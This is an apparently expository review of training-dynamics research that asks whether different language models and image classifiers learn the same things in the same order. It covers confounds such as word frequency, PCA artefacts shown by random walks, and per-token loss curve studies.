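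In their published settings, however, Biderman and colleagues list a warm-up of 1 per cent of training, or about 1,430 steps. By that figure, the shift came more than 18,000 steps after the warm-up ended, when the learning rate had fallen only slightly from its peak, so the end of the warm-up is an unlikely cause. Some doubt remains because the post used the first release of Pythia, while the published settings describe a later one, for which the team retrained the models. But the paper's list of changes between the releases does not mention the warm-up.

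In the first release, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens, while the other two in the post used 2 million, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*. EleutherAI relabelled the checkpoints so that the same label meant the same number of tokens. The checkpoint labelled 20,000 therefore came after 20,000 weight updates in the two models with smaller batches, but after 10,000 in the other three.

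The shift came after about 42 billion tokens in every model but after different numbers of updates, which narrows down the possible causes. By then, however, all five models had also seen the same text and completed 14 per cent of their learning-rate schedules. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether the shift depended on the amount of text, something in those particular batches, or the schedule.

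They also can't show how much the timing varies by chance, because the post had only one run per size. One commenter suggested adding a second seed for each size or, as a substitute that would take less compute, comparing each model with its counterpart trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates. One of the post's authors agreed to try the substitute. If the shift also came at step 20,000 in those models, the particular batches would be a less likely cause, because removing duplicates changes which text the model sees at each step. The comparison would be of little use for testing whether the schedule caused the shift, because the schedule was the same for both versions.

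Even a well-replicated shift would not show that the models had learned the same things. A distribution of weights records how many weights have each value but not where they are in the network. Shuffling a model's weights at random would leave the distribution unchanged but ruin the model. The post also found finer differences between model sizes, such as which layers developed unusually dominant patterns in their attention weights.

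### A common cause

Averaging and trends are less of a problem if we record when each of two models learns each word and compare the learning times. The times can still agree because of how often each word appears in the training text, since any method that learns from examples will tend to learn common words sooner.

Suppose the learning times in each of two models have a correlation of −0.8 with word frequency, which is negative because common words come earlier. Suppose also that the models have nothing else in common. Their learning times will then correlate with each other at

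(−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64

A researcher who found this correlation might reasonably call it strong, but word frequency accounts for all of it.

Partial correlation measures what is left after allowing for such a cause. In effect, we use word frequency to predict each model's learning times, subtract the predictions, and correlate the two sets of errors. The result can be calculated directly from three ordinary correlations:

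partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AF × r_BF) / √((1 − r_AF²) × (1 − r_BF²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two models, and r_AF and r_BF are their correlations with frequency. If r_AB is 0.64, the numerator is zero, so frequency accounts for all of the correlation between the models. If r_AB is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.26/0.36, or 0.72, so the models share a good deal beyond frequency.

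Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of the variables we have measured. Suppose the real cause is how often a word appears in a certain kind of sentence, and our frequency count correlates with that at 0.9. If each model's learning times have a correlation of magnitude 0.8 with the real cause, their correlation with our count will have magnitude 0.72. The partial correlation between the models is then 0.25, even though they share nothing beyond that one cause. A small positive result may therefore mean only that our count measures the cause imperfectly.

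### Choices made in the analysis

Researchers also make choices when they prepare a plot, and several common ones make curves look more alike.

Smoothing replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, which makes noisy curves easier to read. It also makes neighbouring points depend on each other, as in Yule's series. Two unrelated series of pure noise with 100 checkpoints each will typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. Smoothing both over 20 neighbouring checkpoints raises the typical size to about 0.4. Smoothing is sometimes unavoidable, but any baseline then needs the same smoothing.

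A logarithmic axis gives most of a plot's width to early training. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 143,000, the first 1 per cent of training takes up 61 per cent of the width, and the last 90 per cent takes up only 19 per cent. Two models that start alike and later diverge will therefore look similar across most of the plot, although they would look different across most of a plot with a linear axis.

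The choice of progress axis can reverse a finding. Suppose a small model learns a fact after 10 billion tokens, and a model ten times as large learns it after 5 billion. The large model learned it first when progress is measured in tokens, but the small model learned it first when progress is measured in computation, because each token takes roughly ten times as much computation in the large model. The order in which one model learns different things within a run is a safer measure, because it is the same whether progress is counted in steps, tokens or computation.

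Rescaling each curve with its own fitted constants can make different curves look alike. The trends in the earlier table are up to 0.74 nats apart. If we rescale each one to start at 1 and end at 0, which uses two constants per model, the largest gap is only about 6 per cent of the total fall, although the exponents still differ by just as much. Stretching the time axis so that both curves reach their halfway point together would force them to agree at a third point. When rescaled loss curves collapse onto one another, the match may likewise be partly due to the rescaling.

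Other analyses can mislead in similar ways. Reducing a trajectory to two dimensions can give it a shape it did not have before, and changing the rule for when a skill counts as learned can change the order in which skills appear.

### An order set by the data is still a shared order

If every model learns common words before rare ones, the models still learn in the same order, even if word frequency explains it. A researcher who wants to predict what the next model will learn first may not care whether frequency is the reason.

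The reply is right about order agreement. If two models' learning times correlate at 0.64 because of word frequency, their learning orders are still partly similar. The partial correlation concerns the cause of that similarity, not its existence. Likewise, two curves that bend together because of a shared schedule still have similar shapes.

But the reply doesn't extend to whether models make the same predictions or use the same mechanisms, since a shared learning order establishes neither. It doesn't address the averaging example either, because those models learned the two halves in opposite orders, leaving no shared order to explain.

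The cause also determines which models should share an order. If the order comes from word frequency, it should appear in any model trained on similar text, and it should change if researchers make rare words common. If it comes from the sequence of batches, it should disappear when the text is reshuffled. Hacohen and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers and found that the common order disappeared when the labels were random.

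If frequency explains the whole order, the finding is less interesting as a fact about language models, because a program that only counted words might learn them in much the same order. The more distinctive claim, that models agree beyond what simple properties of the text would predict, needs more evidence than two matching curves.

### What a sounder comparison needs

A sounder comparison uses several seeds for each model size and varies the starting weights separately from the data order. With three sets of starting weights and three data orders, researchers can train nine models of one size. These form 36 pairs, of which nine share only their starting weights, nine share only their data order and 18 share neither. If the pairs with the same data order are more alike than the pairs that share neither, the data order explains the extra similarity.

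Compute limits how many times a model can be trained. Biderman and colleagues report that one training run took 510 GPU-hours for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 1,030 for the 160-million one and 72,300 for the 12-billion one. Nine runs at each of the two smaller sizes would together take less than a fifth of the GPU-hours of a single run at the largest.

We can also use the repeated runs to estimate how much of the disagreement between sizes is noise. Suppose learning times correlate at 0.9 between seeds of a small model and at 0.8 between seeds of a large one. Even if size made no difference to the underlying order, we should expect a correlation of only about √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.85, between a small model and a large one. A correlation well below that, such as 0.5, would point to a real difference.

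A null model provides the other end of the scale. For learning times, researchers can group words of similar frequency, shuffle one model's learning times within each group, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement frequency alone would produce. If that were 0.64, as in the earlier example, results between 0.64 and 0.85 would be interesting. For loss curves, the null model could be a generic trend adjusted for the learning-rate schedule, and researchers would compare the residuals.

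Finally, the claim should predict results that researchers did not use to develop it. *ScheduleFree+* fitted its formula to the loss between 5 and 15 per cent of a run and predicted the rest with high accuracy, but this tests only the shape of one curve within one run. To test order agreement, researchers would use existing models to predict which words or skills come first, fix the measurements and the acceptable error in advance, and then train a new model with a different size, seed and data order. The predicted order would have to match the new model's more closely than an order based on word frequency does.

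## Pictures of training trajectories in two or three dimensions

A training trajectory may consist of millions of numbers at each checkpoint. Researchers compress it into two or three dimensions to look at it. The result is often a smooth curve that looks much the same from run to run, but some of that smoothness comes from the compression.

### How principal component analysis works

The usual method of compression is principal component analysis (PCA). Researchers first record the same set of numbers at every checkpoint, such as the model's weights or its predictions on a fixed set of inputs. Each checkpoint is then a point in a space with one dimension per number. PCA takes these points through the following steps:

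1. Subtract the average of each number across checkpoints, which centres the points on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the centred points vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance. This is the second component, and later components follow in the same way.
4. Calculate each checkpoint's position along the first two or three components, and plot these positions.

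For example, a model's losses on two tokens might be 6 and 5 nats at the first checkpoint, 4 and 4 at the second, and 2 and 3 at the third. Subtracting each token's average loss gives the points (2, 1), (0, 0) and (−2, −1). These lie on one line, so a single component accounts for all the variance, and the checkpoints' positions along it are 2.24, 0 and −2.24. Real data never fit a line perfectly, so researchers report the share of the variance that each component accounts for.

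Models of different sizes can be shown in the same plot using their predictions on the same inputs, but not using their weights, because each size has a different number of weights.

### A random walk also gives a smooth curve

A high share of variance in the first few components may seem to show that training follows a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no purpose at all. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a step in a random direction. They proved that when a walk is long and the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, its position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to

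cos(πkt/n) / k

The first component moves from one extreme to the other, while the second moves from one extreme to the other and back. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which looks like a smooth, deliberate arc. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the formula.

Random walks in a very high-dimensional space all give nearly the same PCA plot, because two random directions in such a space are almost exactly at right angles. If every step has length 1, then by Pythagoras's theorem two points m steps apart on a walk are at a distance of about √m. The distances between points are therefore nearly the same in every such walk, and a PCA plot depends only on those distances, apart from mirror images.

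Slow waves dominate because each step moves all the later points. Random steps add up to large, gradual swings, while rapid back-and-forth movements stay small. With steps of length 1, the total variance along component k is about n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all components is π²/6, so the total is n²/6, and component k holds a share of

(n² / (π²k²)) / (n²/6) = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. Together they account for 83 per cent of the variance in a path through thousands of dimensions.

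Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and applied PCA to its weights. The share of variance explained by each component resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift. The first component's share was larger than in a random walk without drift, especially late in training, and the other shares generally matched. The network did learn, reaching 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so this kind of plot cannot easily distinguish learning from a random walk.

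Separate PCAs of two unrelated random walks will produce the same smooth arc, so an arc that appears in several runs is not evidence that they learned the same things. Applying one PCA to two runs together is a harder test, because unrelated walks from the same starting point would move apart along the first component.

### Turning points in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied PCA to the outputs of two small transformers at successive checkpoints. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained with one seed. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained with five seeds on linear regression. It had to infer the rule connecting several example inputs and outputs, then use it to predict the next output.

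The shares of variance they reported are close to those of a random walk, particularly for the language model.

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

We would therefore expect roughly the same smooth curve in Hoogland and colleagues' language-model plots even if the outputs had drifted at random. But they were mainly interested in what they call forms, which are moments when the curve turns sharply or briefly circles a fixed point in every pairwise plot of the first three components.

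A random walk's curve also has turning points. Its second component reverses halfway through the recording, and its third component reverses at one-third and two-thirds of the way through. These times depend on the recording's length, so if we discarded the second half of the walk, the second component would reverse in the middle of the remaining half. A turning point in a training trajectory therefore needs support from a measurement that does not depend on the plot.

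Hoogland and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a model's weights can change without raising the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. A weight that raises the loss in proportion to the square of its change adds 1/2 to λ, one that raises it in proportion to the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that has no effect adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simpler model.

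To estimate the coefficient, the researchers sampled weights around each checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then marked a boundary between stages of training wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off. In the language model, the boundaries came at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 of 50,000. The forms came at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of the four boundaries.

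Other tests suggest that the stages are real changes in the model. By about step 900, the model's predictions were close to those based only on how often each token follows the current one. In the next stage, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. By the end of the fourth stage, it had begun to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, which is called in-context learning.

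The turning points, or forms, matched the stage boundaries less closely in the regression model. In the seed that Hoogland and colleagues describe in detail, the boundaries came at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000, and the forms at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The last form falls well inside the fourth stage, and they suggest that it may mark a further substage. It may, but if any unmatched form can count as a new substage, the forms can no longer be used to test the stages.

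The coefficient also has weaknesses. Its theory applies at a minimum of the loss, but the researchers used it throughout training, and the boundaries depend on choices such as how much to smooth the curve. However, it is calculated from the weights around a single checkpoint, without comparing checkpoints, so the random-walk effect cannot explain why it levels off near a turning point.

All five regression runs went through the stages in the same order, with slight differences in timing. This is the best evidence in this work that different runs agree, although the task was very simple. A revised version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), defines the stages by the coefficient alone. It reports similar stages in runs with other seeds but explicitly does not claim that the developments are universal.

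### Image classifiers on a common path

The largest study of this kind, *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023), put all its runs into one plot. It trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations varied the network design (including convolutional networks, transformers and simple fully connected networks), training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and used ten random sets of starting weights. Saving about 70 checkpoints per run gave 151,407 in total.

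For each checkpoint, they recorded the probabilities that the network gave to the ten classes for each of the 50,000 training images. Ten probabilities must add up to one, which leaves nine free numbers per image and 450,000 dimensions overall. They measured the distance between two networks with the formula

distance = −(1/N) × Σ ln Σ √(p × q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer sum over the N images. Two networks that always give the same probabilities are at a distance of 0. If one gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the other gives 0.5 for each, that image contributes 0.11. A network that gives ten classes equal probability is at a distance of 1.15 from the correct labels.

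Mao and colleagues then applied a variant of PCA to these distances. Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the "explained stress", a measure of how well the plot preserves the distances, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84 per cent.

A figure of 76 per cent would mean little for a single run, because three dimensions would capture about 92 per cent of one random walk on the same measure. But 2,296 unrelated walks would move in different directions, and three dimensions would capture less than 1 per cent of them together. Random walks therefore don't explain the result, so the runs must have had a great deal in common.

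But some of the similarity between the networks' paths is unsurprising, because nearly all networks start close to an even guess and those that train successfully end close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues could build a similar plot from four points: the even guess, the correct labels, and two averages of the networks, one from early in training and one from late. They suggest that the networks follow the same path because they fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last, as Hacohen and colleagues had found.

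They also trained networks on artificial data, some of which deliberately lacked the structure typical of real data sets. These trajectories were low-dimensional too, with ten dimensions capturing 87 per cent of the stress, so a low-dimensional plot can arise without natural images. Mao and colleagues attribute the low dimensionality to the structure of typical data sets and to the common starting point. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues from linear models that it comes from the task itself.

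The distances between runs are better evidence than the plot, because Mao and colleagues calculated them in all 450,000 dimensions. They compared networks at equal progress, meaning an equal fraction of the way from the even guess to the correct labels, so that networks that learned at different speeds could still match. The trajectories formed two main groups, with convolutional networks in one and fully connected networks and transformers in the other. Within each group, networks at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average.

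By a rough calculation, two networks that had each fully learned a random half of the images and were still guessing on the rest would be about 0.58 apart, because they would disagree completely on about half the images. Real networks learn images gradually, and the reported average includes the start and end of training, where the networks must be close. Even so, an average distance of 0.1 suggests that they were learning many of the same images at the same stage.

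Network design made the most difference to the path, followed by the training algorithm and batch size. Random starting weights made little difference. Size also made little difference when the design was similar. A residual network (the same family as ResNet-50) with 43.9 million weights followed nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, but moved along it faster.

Networks that fit the training labels perfectly have to agree on the training images, so predictions on new images are a harder test of agreement. The designs diverged more clearly on these, with typical error rates ranging from 9.6 per cent for the large residual network to 39.7 per cent for the fully connected ones. Networks of the same design still tended to make the same mistakes.

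The networks agreed in their predictions but not in their weights. When Mao and colleagues applied PCA to the weights of runs that differed only in their starting weights, a few components could not describe them, and the share of variance those components explained fell in proportion to the number of runs. The networks may still have worked the same way inside, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weights without changing the computation. The study included only image classifiers, so its evidence for agreement in predictions does not cover language models.

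### UMAP pictures of four language models

Another common method, UMAP, finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions to keep those neighbours close together. Nearby points in a UMAP plot are usually similar, but the distances between distant groups are unreliable, and the plot can make sparse and crowded regions look equally dense.

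In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP on four seeds of the 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The seeds differed in starting weights and batch order. Each plot shows one checkpoint, and each point is a token in its context. The points are not successive positions on a path, so the random-walk result does not apply directly.

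The position of each token depends on 16 numbers that Wang and colleagues call susceptibilities, one for each of the model's attention heads. To calculate them, they made small random changes to a head's weights and measured whether changes that raised the model's overall loss also tended to worsen its prediction of that token. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token.

At the end of training, the plot of 260,000 tokens was a long, thin shape that Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent". Different types of token, such as numbers, the beginnings of words and the ends of words, occupied different stripes. Spaces that followed other spaces formed a protruding "spacing fin". The plots for all four seeds had these features, and Wang and colleagues describe the similarity as "an astonishing degree of universality".

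The long, thin shape is weak evidence of this. In the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, one principal component held 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training, and almost any data with one dominant direction will look long and thin. The arrangement of the token types is more informative. Wang and colleagues redrew the plots with neighbourhoods of very different sizes and ignored any feature that did not appear in every plot, so the fin is unlikely to be an artefact of one UMAP setting. However, it was not visible in a plot of the first three principal components.

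The conclusion that the seeds match still rests largely on looking at the plots. The main numerical support is a set of curves showing the average susceptibility of each token type to each head over training. These curves had broadly similar shapes across seeds and differed most after the curves for different token types separated. Models trained from different seeds also used different heads for some of the same functions.

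Development also varied between seeds. In two of the four, a cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the main body during training, and Wang and colleagues did not find out why. The other two may have gone through a brief separation between checkpoints, since the plots cover only four checkpoints and the stages came at slightly different times in each seed.

A direct measurement could replace much of this visual comparison. Researchers could run all four models on the same tokens, use each token's 16 susceptibilities to calculate the distance between every pair of tokens, and correlate these distances across seeds. This would work even if the models used different heads for the same job, because the distances do not depend on the order of the heads. Repeating the calculation with tokens shuffled within each type would show whether the correlation reflects individual tokens or only their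 broad types.

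## Loss followed token by token

A per-token loss curve tracks a model's loss on one token in one context during training. Two models that learn in opposite orders can have identical average losses, but their per-token curves will differ. Collecting the data takes little extra work, since calculating an average loss already requires calculating the loss on every token.

A single token's loss curve is noisy and may rise as well as fall, so researchers need a rule that turns each curve into a category or a learning time before they can compare learning orders. The learning time is the point in training at which the token counts as learned. Much of what researchers find depends on which rule they choose.

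### Sorting tokens by trend

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, sorted tokens into three categories. They studied six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models used the same tokenization and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. The researchers measured the perplexity of 102,350 tokens from Project Gutenberg books at 18 to 36 checkpoints of each model. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave that token.

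To classify a token, they chose a starting checkpoint, such as the one 10 per cent of the way through training. They divided the token's perplexity at each later checkpoint by its perplexity at the start, and fitted a straight line to the results:

perplexity at checkpoint i / perplexity at starting checkpoint j = α + β × (i − j)

A token had a downward trend if its slope β was significantly below zero (p < 0.05), which the researchers took to mean that the model was still learning it. It had an upward trend, which they call forgetting, if β was significantly above zero. A token with neither trend was stagnated, or already learned, if its starting and ending perplexities were both within 5 per cent of its average. For example, a token with perplexities of 20, 18, 16 and 14 has a downward trend, while one with 20, 20.4, 19.8 and 20.2 is stagnated.

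As training went on, more tokens stagnated and fewer followed either of the other trends. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10 per cent of training also stayed level in the larger models. But perplexity on the tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model was still falling in the smaller ones. Xia and colleagues concluded that a large model's stagnated tokens are roughly a superset of a small model's. Hacohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers.

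The tokens with upward trends behaved less predictably. Xia and colleagues selected the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10 per cent of training. In the larger models, the perplexity of these tokens rose and later fell again. This is a form of double descent, in which a model's performance improves, worsens and then improves again. When the researchers used the 6.7-billion-parameter model to select the tokens instead, only the 175-billion-parameter model reached the second improvement. They did not find out why this happens or what the tokens have in common.

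The rule cannot distinguish a token that a model has learned from one that it never learns, because a token with a perplexity of 5,000 throughout training would also count as stagnated. It also treats checkpoints as evenly spaced, although they were closer together early in training. The significance test assumes that successive checkpoints are independent, which they are not, so it will find too many trends. These problems matter less when the researchers choose tokens with one model and follow them in another, since a trend that appeared by chance in one model would reappear in another only by chance.

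### Models compared at equal perplexity

Xia and colleagues also plotted each group's perplexity against validation perplexity, which is perplexity on a broad collection of held-out text. The curves for different model sizes largely overlapped, so models with the same validation perplexity had similar perplexity on each group of tokens, regardless of size. The curves for average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks overlapped in the same way.

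Some overlap is unavoidable because validation perplexity is calculated from the average loss over tokens like these. If two models have the same perplexity, one can't be better than the other on every group. But they could still have differed on individual groups, particularly those where predictions got worse while the model improved overall.

The exception was a group of tokens chosen because their loss trended upward in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their loss kept rising in that model but rose and then fell in the larger models, even at the same validation perplexity. Xia and colleagues suggest that models with equal perplexity may differ in edge cases. The selection method could also explain part of the difference, since tokens selected for rising loss in one model will include some whose loss rose there by chance. Consistent with this, when Xia and colleagues repeated the selection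 with other models, the model used to choose the tokens again differed from the rest, which followed a similar trend.

The researchers then looked for texts on which small models do better than large ones. They tried replacing words with random ones and using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the larger models still had lower perplexity. So they generated text with two models at once. At each step, they took the 125-million-parameter model's probability for every possible next token, subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's, discarded tokens with negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example, if the small model gives a token 0.30 and the large one gives it 0.10, the token gets 0.20 before rescaling.

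The resulting text was grammatical but implausible, with sentences such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Among fully trained models, perplexity on this text rose with model size, including for sizes not used to generate it and for GPT-Neo, a separate family of models. Perplexity fell throughout training in the 125-million-parameter model, but it fell and then rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues believe that every model goes through a stage in which it assigns such text increasing probability, and that the smallest model never gets past this stage.

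These texts show that models of different sizes can make different predictions even when they have the same validation perplexity. They don't show how common such differences are in ordinary text, because the researchers built the texts to bring them out.

### Does this establish a common order?

Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes "learn the same phenomena in the same order", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The rule classified only about 60 per cent of tokens, because the loss curves of the rest were too erratic to fit any category. The average curves of these unclassified tokens also followed different trends in different models, though each model had its own set of them.

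The larger problem is that the comparisons average over groups of tokens. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model and a larger model have both learned a group by 10 per cent of training, we know that both learned those tokens early, but not which tokens either model learned first. Two models could learn the tokens within a group in opposite orders and still have the same group curve. To test whether models learn individual tokens in the same order, Xia and colleagues would have needed to measure when each model learned each token and correlate those times between models.

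The study had only one training run per model size, so we can't tell how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance. The result suggests that OPT models of different sizes learn broad groups of tokens in a similar order when they train on the same text.

### A million tokens in five runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, compared the loss on individual tokens between seeds. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture five times on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. Each run started from different weights, used a different data order, and made about six passes through the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the loss on the same million held-out tokens at each one.

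They measured loss in bits, using the logarithm to base 2, and called it surprisal. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Because the raw curves were noisy, they fitted a smoothed curve to each one and then described every token with five measures:

- Final surprisal is the average surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- Variability across steps is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same period.
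- Age of acquisition is the logarithm of the training step at which the smoothed curve first gets halfway from the surprisal of a random guess to its own lowest point.
- Forgettability is the sum of all the rises in the smoothed curve, each measured from a low point to the next high point.
- Variability across runs is the average squared distance between the token's smoothed curves in different runs.

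The table shows how well each measure agreed between runs and how much of its variation between tokens the researchers could predict from the text. They used six predictors: the token's frequency, its probability given the previous four tokens, the length of the context, how common the words in the context were, the variety of contexts in which the token appears, and its part of speech.

| Measure | Correlation between runs | Variance explained by frequency | Variance explained by all six predictors |
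|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.98 | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| Variability across steps | 0.65 | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 0.79 | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| Variability across runs | 0.80 | 19.5% | 28.1% |

For variability across runs, which needs several runs to calculate, the correlation is between different sets of three runs.

The correlation of 0.84 for age of acquisition is direct evidence that models trained from different seeds learn tokens in a similar order. Chang and colleagues also compared whole curves and found that a token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens. But that figure reflects more than timing, because two curves can be close simply by ending at the same surprisal, and the runs agreed almost perfectly on final surprisal.

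### What is left after frequency

Frequency alone explained 76.3 per cent of the variance in age of acquisition, with common tokens coming first. This is partly because the halfway mark is easy to reach. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If a token's surprisal eventually falls to 4 bits, the halfway mark is 9.8 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 900. Any such token that makes up more than 1 in 900 of the training text will reach the mark as soon as the model has learned how common each token is, before it uses context.

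The measure also assigns an age of acquisition to tokens that the model never learns. If a token's surprisal only falls to 15 bits, the halfway mark is 15.3 bits, which the model may reach almost immediately. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the previous four tokens but had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 96 per cent of them, the model never improved on a random guess by more than 5 per cent.

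The partial correlation described earlier estimates how much the runs agree beyond what the text features predict. The percentages in the table are for averages over the five runs. Single runs are noisier, so all six features together should explain about 68 per cent of the variance in one run's ages of acquisition. If two runs had only these features in common, they would correlate at about 0.68. The actual correlation is 0.84, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.5.

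The same calculation gives about 0.7 for forgettability. So runs with different seeds agreed quite strongly on which tokens became harder to predict during training, and the six features explain little of that agreement. Both estimates are rough because partial correlation can't remove the effects of unmeasured causes, but frequency doesn't account for everything these runs have in common.

### Sudden changes that several runs share

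Chang and colleagues found that surprisal rose and fell suddenly for many tokens, often with similar peaks and dips in all five runs. They illustrated this with individual tokens, such as "lane" in "fastlane", a software tool. The correlation for forgettability supports the finding across all one million tokens, although forgettability measures the total size of the rises, not when they happened.

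A rise in surprisal does not always mean the model has got worse. Early in training, a model predicts mainly by how common each token is. When it starts to use the preceding words, its surprisal rises on tokens that are common in general but unusual in that position, even though its predictions improve on average. Some rises were temporary. Among 269 tokens that ended with very low surprisal despite high forgettability, 92 per cent had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits earlier in training.

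Each run read the text in a different order, so no particular batch can have caused a change that all five shared. Chang and colleagues argue that such changes must depend on what the model has already learned, so that some abilities can develop only after others. The learning-rate schedule, which was the same in every run, seems unlikely to explain the changes by itself. The learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps and then fell steadily for the remaining 990,000, yet the loss on different tokens changed abruptly at different times during that steady decline.

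After the first 1,000 steps, the five runs' surprisals on the million tokens always had a correlation above 0.95, but the degree of similarity changed during training. The runs were most alike when their predictions were closest to simple token frequencies. Their agreement then declined slowly until around the time they most resembled a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the previous four, and rose again for the rest of training. The early similarity may therefore reflect only that every model learns token frequencies first, while the later rise suggests that the runs moved towards similar solutions.

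Chang and colleagues tested only one model size, so their study can't show whether small and large models learn individual tokens in the same order.

### Learning as a single drop

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* uses per-token loss curves to explain why average loss falls smoothly, closely following a power law. It considers three explanations. The power law might come from training dynamics, such as the optimisation method and its schedule. Each token's loss might follow its own power law. Or each token might improve in one short burst, with the bursts spread over training so that their average looks smooth. The paper favours the third explanation, which resembles earlier theories such as the quantization model, in which a model acquires skills in separate pieces.

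They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each token's loss:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is progress through training and ℓ_post is the level at which the loss settles. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ, the learning time, is the centre of the drop. If a token's loss falls from 6 nats to 2, then ℓ_post is 2 and Δ is 4. At time τ, σ equals one half and the loss is 4 nats. The middle 80 per cent of the drop spans about 4.4/λ on the scale of a, so a higher λ means a more sudden drop. Δ can be negative, for tokens whose loss rises.

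The rate at which the fitted loss falls is Δ × λ × σ × (1 − σ). This is a symmetrical bump centred on τ, which the researchers call a learning pulse. They shifted every token's pulse so that its centre was at zero and averaged the results to get a typical pulse, g. Then they tried to reconstruct the speed at which the overall loss falls, L′, from g and the distribution of learning times, p:

L′(a) ≈ (p ∗ g)(a) = ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

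The star stands for convolution, which here means placing a copy of the typical pulse at every token's learning time and averaging the copies. When many tokens are learned at about the same time, the overall loss falls quickly. If a typical token's loss drops by 0.8 nats and 5 per cent of tokens are learned in one stretch of training, the average loss falls by about 0.04 nats in that stretch.

The reconstruction closely matched the real speed in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. It also worked in two larger experiments that compared separate training runs. In one, the researchers trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, each time on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. In the other, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. In these experiments, a token's learning time is the amount of data or the model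 size at which its loss drops, rather than a point within a run.

The study's appendix repeats the analysis with a much smaller model of 19 million parameters, using four combinations of three training text mixtures and two tokenizers. The reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variance in how fast the loss fell, so it does not seem to depend on one design or data set.

On average, the models learned tokens in books, research papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics, and those in code last. They learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens they could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context.

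### How much the seeds and sizes agree

Nearly all of the more than 110 runs varied the model's size, the amount of data or the training settings, so they are weaker evidence about whether models learn alike than their number suggests. None of the reported results compares the order in which small and large models learned individual tokens. That comparison would supply the item-by-item test missing from the work of Xia and colleagues.

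To compare seeds, the researchers trained the model two more times and plotted the loss of representative tokens from all three runs. Each plotted token's loss fell in a similar way and at a very similar time in every run. The researchers did not report how closely learning times agreed across seeds for all tokens, so the correlation of 0.84 that Chang and colleagues measured is better evidence, though it comes from a smaller model and a different definition of learning time.

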